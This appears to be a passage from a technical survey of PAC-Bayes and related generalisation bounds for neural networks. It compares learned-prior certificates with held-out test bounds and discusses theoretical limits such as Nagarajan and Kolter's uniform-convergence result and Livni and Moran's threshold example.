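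The worst-case standard is severe because a measure that works for nearly every combination of settings still fails if it does badly on one. Valle-Pérez and Louis took the more practical view that the right test depends on how the bound will be used. A bound used to design an architecture has to respond correctly to changes in architecture, while one used to decide whether to collect more data has to fall at the right rate as the training set grows. They listed seven requirements: a bound should behave correctly when the data's complexity, the training set size, the architecture or the optimiser changes, and it should be tight, efficient to compute and rigorous.

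Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for small changes in training that barely affect the test error but substantially change a generalisation measure. For a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST with SGD, the path norm was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as the set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the set grew. They also proved that, for networks whose output does not change when the weights are rescaled, two different training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while measures that depend on the size of the weights differ by orders of magnitude.

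The PAC-Bayes measure with its prior at the origin was less sensitive to such changes. However, it gave nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors differ greatly and fall at different rates as the training set grows. It was also largely insensitive to wrong labels. Optimised certificates vary more with both the dataset and the labels. The best certificates with random priors are about 13% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, and in the 2017 search, the divergence was 39 times as large on random labels as on true ones.

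The measure that did well in these tests is also a PAC-Bayes bound, but one that looks at the functions a network computes and not at its weights. Let p be the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior P labels every training example correctly. Take Q to be P restricted to those networks. Its empirical risk is zero and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p), so the certificate is

1 − exp( −[ ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ).

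The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis has this form, apart from the smaller logarithmic terms. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, it was non-vacuous and followed the test error as the data, architecture or training set size changed. Symmetries and rescalings do not loosen the bound, because it groups together networks that compute the same function.

Because p is hard to compute, the experiments used an approximation that treats the outputs of a very wide network as a Gaussian process, so the numbers are not fully rigorous. The bound also does not account for how training finds the weights, so it cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or, as Zhang and Louis add, feature learning, which matters a great deal on some data sets.

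### Against a held-out test

One of the fully connected MNIST networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues allows a direct comparison with an ordinary test. They trained the centre of its prior on 30,000 images, and the resulting network has a test error of 2.02%. Assume that it also errs on 2.02% of the other 30,000 training images, which it has not seen. At the same confidence as their certificate, 96.5%, the Chernoff form of the held-out bound gives

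kl( 0.0202 ‖ R ) ≤ ln(1/0.035) / 30,000 ≈ 0.00011, so R ≤ 2.24%.

The exact binomial bound would be about 2.17%. The PAC-Bayes certificate is 2.79%, and it would be higher if the calculation divided by only the 30,000 images left for the bound. Training the posterior on all the data did not compensate for the difference, because the stochastic predictor's test error is also 2.02%.

An even split is not the best choice for a held-out test either. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same architecture in the ordinary way on 96% of the images and got a test error of 1.52%. If training on 90% gives about the same error, a test on the remaining 6,000 images would certify an error just under 2.0%.

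Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, made this comparison on equal terms for 14 published certificates with learned priors. In each case they kept the original split and computed a test bound for the network at the prior's centre. They made the same assumption, that the error on the unused examples equals the published test error. The test bound was lower in 13 of the 14 cases, by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Eight of the 14 cases follow.

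| Data set and network | Test error at the prior's centre | Test bound | PAC-Bayes certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spambase | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Bioresponse | 26.1% | 29.1% | 31.8% |
| Mammography | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Electricity | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half of the data for the prior | 25.2% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
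| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data for the prior | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the paper counts 30,000 or 18,000 images left for the test, but there were 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting this raises the test bounds by less than 0.1 points. On Electricity, the exception, the posterior presumably improved on the prior by more than the KL term and the other penalties added to the bound. PAC-Bayes is supposed to work this way, but this seems to be rare with learned priors.

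The same arithmetic applies to the 23% bound that Dziugaite and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 using 90% of the data for the prior. Their predictor erred on 20% of the remaining 5,000 images, so a test-set bound computed on those images would be about 21%. If the same architecture kept its error of about 16% when trained with plain SGD on 90% of the images, the test-set bound would be about 17%.

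Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues defend the method because it uses every example both to learn the predictor and to certify it, which they call self-certified learning. A held-out test covers only a network that never saw the test examples, so its guarantee does not extend to a network retrained on all the data. The advantage of using every example is real but usually small with tens of thousands of images, because adding the held-out examples to the training set would improve the predictor very little.

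### Small samples

PAC-Bayes should have its greatest advantage over test bounds when data are scarce, because setting examples aside hurts most then. Foong and colleagues tested it with only 30 or 60 examples, under conditions they made as favourable to it as they could. Each task was to separate two classes of points on a line. They generated 80,000 tasks at random and trained neural networks to turn a data set into a prior and a posterior with the lowest possible certificate on average. They trained other networks to turn the training part of a data set into a classifier with the lowest possible test bound. They then compared the two approaches on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence.

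The best PAC-Bayes certificates, which used 40% of the examples for the prior, were slightly lower than any Chernoff test bound but higher than the exact binomial test bound. The two forms of test bound differ considerably when there are so few examples. If 40% of 30 examples are used for training, 18 remain for testing, and one error among them gives a bound of 24% in the Chernoff form and 20% in the exact form.

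Foong and colleagues proved that replacing the binary kl with another convex function cannot produce a PAC-Bayes theorem that is tighter on average than the usual bound would be without its ln(2√n) term. In the experiment, the best of these theorems came very close to this limit. Beating the exact test bound would therefore require a different method of proof.

The test bound gave the lower guarantee, but when 40% of the data was used to train its classifier or to learn the PAC-Bayes prior, that classifier made roughly twice as many errors on new data as the PAC-Bayes predictor. Someone with 30 examples therefore has to choose between the lower guarantee and the better predictor. This choice seldom arises for the neural networks in the table above, because learning from the remaining examples hardly improves the predictor.

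### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

Dziugaite and colleagues concede that a held-out test gives the tightest bound, but call it "useless for understanding" because it doesn't explain why a classifier generalises. The 2020 ranking study similarly argues that a test result depends on every detail of one trained network and one distribution, so it can't be used to predict what would happen with a wider network or more data. On this view, a looser bound can be more useful than a test if it identifies the properties that matter for generalisation.

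Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest certificate attainable with any posterior depends on only one property of the prior P, the distribution of empirical risk among networks drawn from it. This distribution gives the fraction of networks that make no training errors, the fraction with 1% training error, and so on. The theorem covers any bound that depends on the posterior Q through its empirical risk r(Q) and its divergence from the prior, as Maurer's does.

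Redistributing any posterior Q's probability among networks with the same training error, in proportion to the prior, leaves r(Q) unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. The best posterior therefore reweights networks by their training error alone. So two architectures whose priors give the same distribution of training errors get the same best certificate, even if they differ in other ways.

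A second theorem shows that moving prior probability towards lower training errors never worsens the best certificate. The best certificate depends on how much probability the prior gives to good networks, not on the prior's average quality. In an example with 500 data points, a prior split equally between a perfect classifier and one that is wrong half the time has an average error of 25%, but its best posterior gets a certificate of about 6%. A prior concentrated on one classifier with an error of 10% gets 15.5%.

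This offers an explanation for why the KL divergence need not grow with the number of weights, which had puzzled experimenters. For the best posterior, the divergence is in effect between two distributions over a single number, the training error. The result holds exactly only when the posterior can be any distribution. With Gaussian posteriors, the arrangement of good networks in weight space still matters. The theorem also does not cover bounds that use the variance of the losses.

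To show how much a good certificate demands of the prior, Picard-Weibel and colleagues worked out the requirement for a bound that Olivier Catoni published in 2004:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ), for a fixed λ > 0.

Certifying an error of 1.5% on MNIST with 60,000 images and 96.5% confidence requires a prior that gives a probability above 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error below 1.65%. A prior with no knowledge of the task would fall far short. Guessing the label of each image independently would reach that training error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that sorted the images perfectly into 20 clusters, two for each digit, and then labelled the clusters at random would label them all correctly with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰.

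The size of this requirement owes a lot to the choice of bound, however. Catoni's 2004 bound is loose at low error rates, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that tighter bounds would ask less of the prior. With Maurer's theorem and no training errors, a certificate of 1.5% leaves room for a divergence of

60,000 × 0.0151 − ln(2√60,000/0.035) ≈ 897 nats.

A prior probability of e⁻⁸⁹⁷, or about 10⁻³⁹⁰, on networks that fit the training set perfectly would be enough. The prior with 20 randomly labelled clusters would easily meet this requirement. This does not affect the theorem, because it covers both bounds, but the MNIST figure does not show that good certificates need a prior that encodes detailed information about the task.

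The more serious objection is that a learned prior gives probability to good networks because SGD on the first part of the data has already found one. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that in this case "PAC-Bayes witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". That seems right for the certificates in the table above. García-Pérez and colleagues set learned priors aside for much the same reason.

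Compression priors show that a bound can be informative even when the prior uses no data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept these results but credit them to compression rather than to the PAC-Bayes theorem. This distinction may matter less than it seems, because no inequality that holds for every data distribution can by itself explain why networks generalise on photographs but not on random labels. The explanation has to come from a property of networks and real data, such as that networks with short descriptions fit true labels well. The theorem then quantifies how much generalisation that property would guarantee.

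By that standard, the explanation is still incomplete. The compressed networks with fixed priors are much less accurate than the networks people use, and Zhang and Louis report that both components of the compression bound, its training error and its complexity term, fail their tests too. The other candidate, the function-based bound, fits the theorem because it measures the prior probability of zero training error.

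### Two limits on what such bounds can prove

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that uniform convergence bounds must fail on some problems where learning succeeds. This large class of bounds limits the gap between risk and empirical risk for every network in some set at once. Shrinking the set to the networks that training returns on typical samples can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where even the smallest such set does not help.

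A simple version uses the same problem as the 100-point example, but every training step has size 1. Each input combines a signal, which is its label y times a fixed vector u, with noise z in a very large number of coordinates. After training on n examples, the weights are n·u in the signal part and the sum of yᵢzᵢ in the noise part. The noise in a new input is almost at right angles to the noise part of the weights, so the signal decides the prediction and the error is close to zero.

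Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the weights trained on the original sample contain each example's own noise, so the margin on each reversed example includes a term of −‖zᵢ‖², which can outweigh the signal's n·‖u‖². The classifier is then wrong on every example of a typical sample, though its true error is nearly zero. Any bound that covers this classifier on all typical samples must allow a gap of almost 100% between sample error and true error.

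The same argument applies to stochastic predictors if the prior does not depend on the sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so with high probability it also holds on the reversed sample for the posterior learned from the original one. If this posterior has an error of 90% on the reversed sample and a true error of 5%, its budget must be at least kl(0.90‖0.05) ≈ 2.4. The divergence between posterior and prior is the same for both samples, so the budget is too, and the certificate on the original sample is therefore also above 90%.

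There are two ways to avoid this problem. Adding enough noise to the weights would remove the details the predictor had memorised about individual examples, so it would no longer fail on the reversed sample. The other way is to use a prior that already reflects the most influential examples, because reversing the noise in the others then has little effect. The learned prior of Dziugaite and colleagues worked this way in the 100-point example, where the training steps shrank.

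The construction also does not show that real networks store their examples in this way. The evidence about real networks is less direct. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, Nagarajan and Kolter found that some common bounds based on spectral norms increase as the training set grows, while the measured error falls.

In 2020, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved a limitation of PAC-Bayes bounds using a very simple learning problem, in which the inputs are numbers and a threshold separates the two classes. A number of examples proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε is enough to learn the threshold with an error of at most ε. But for any algorithm that learns such thresholds, there is a distribution on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large, even if the prior depends on that distribution.

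The hard distributions require an enormous range of possible inputs, so the result has little bearing on ordinary problems. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2³² thresholds gives a divergence of at most about 22 nats. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound on test error is 2.9%.

The result also does not cover priors learned from part of the sample. One can learn a threshold from half of the examples and put both the prior and the posterior entirely on it. The divergence is then zero and the bound is informative for any distribution, but the method is effectively a held-out test on the other half.
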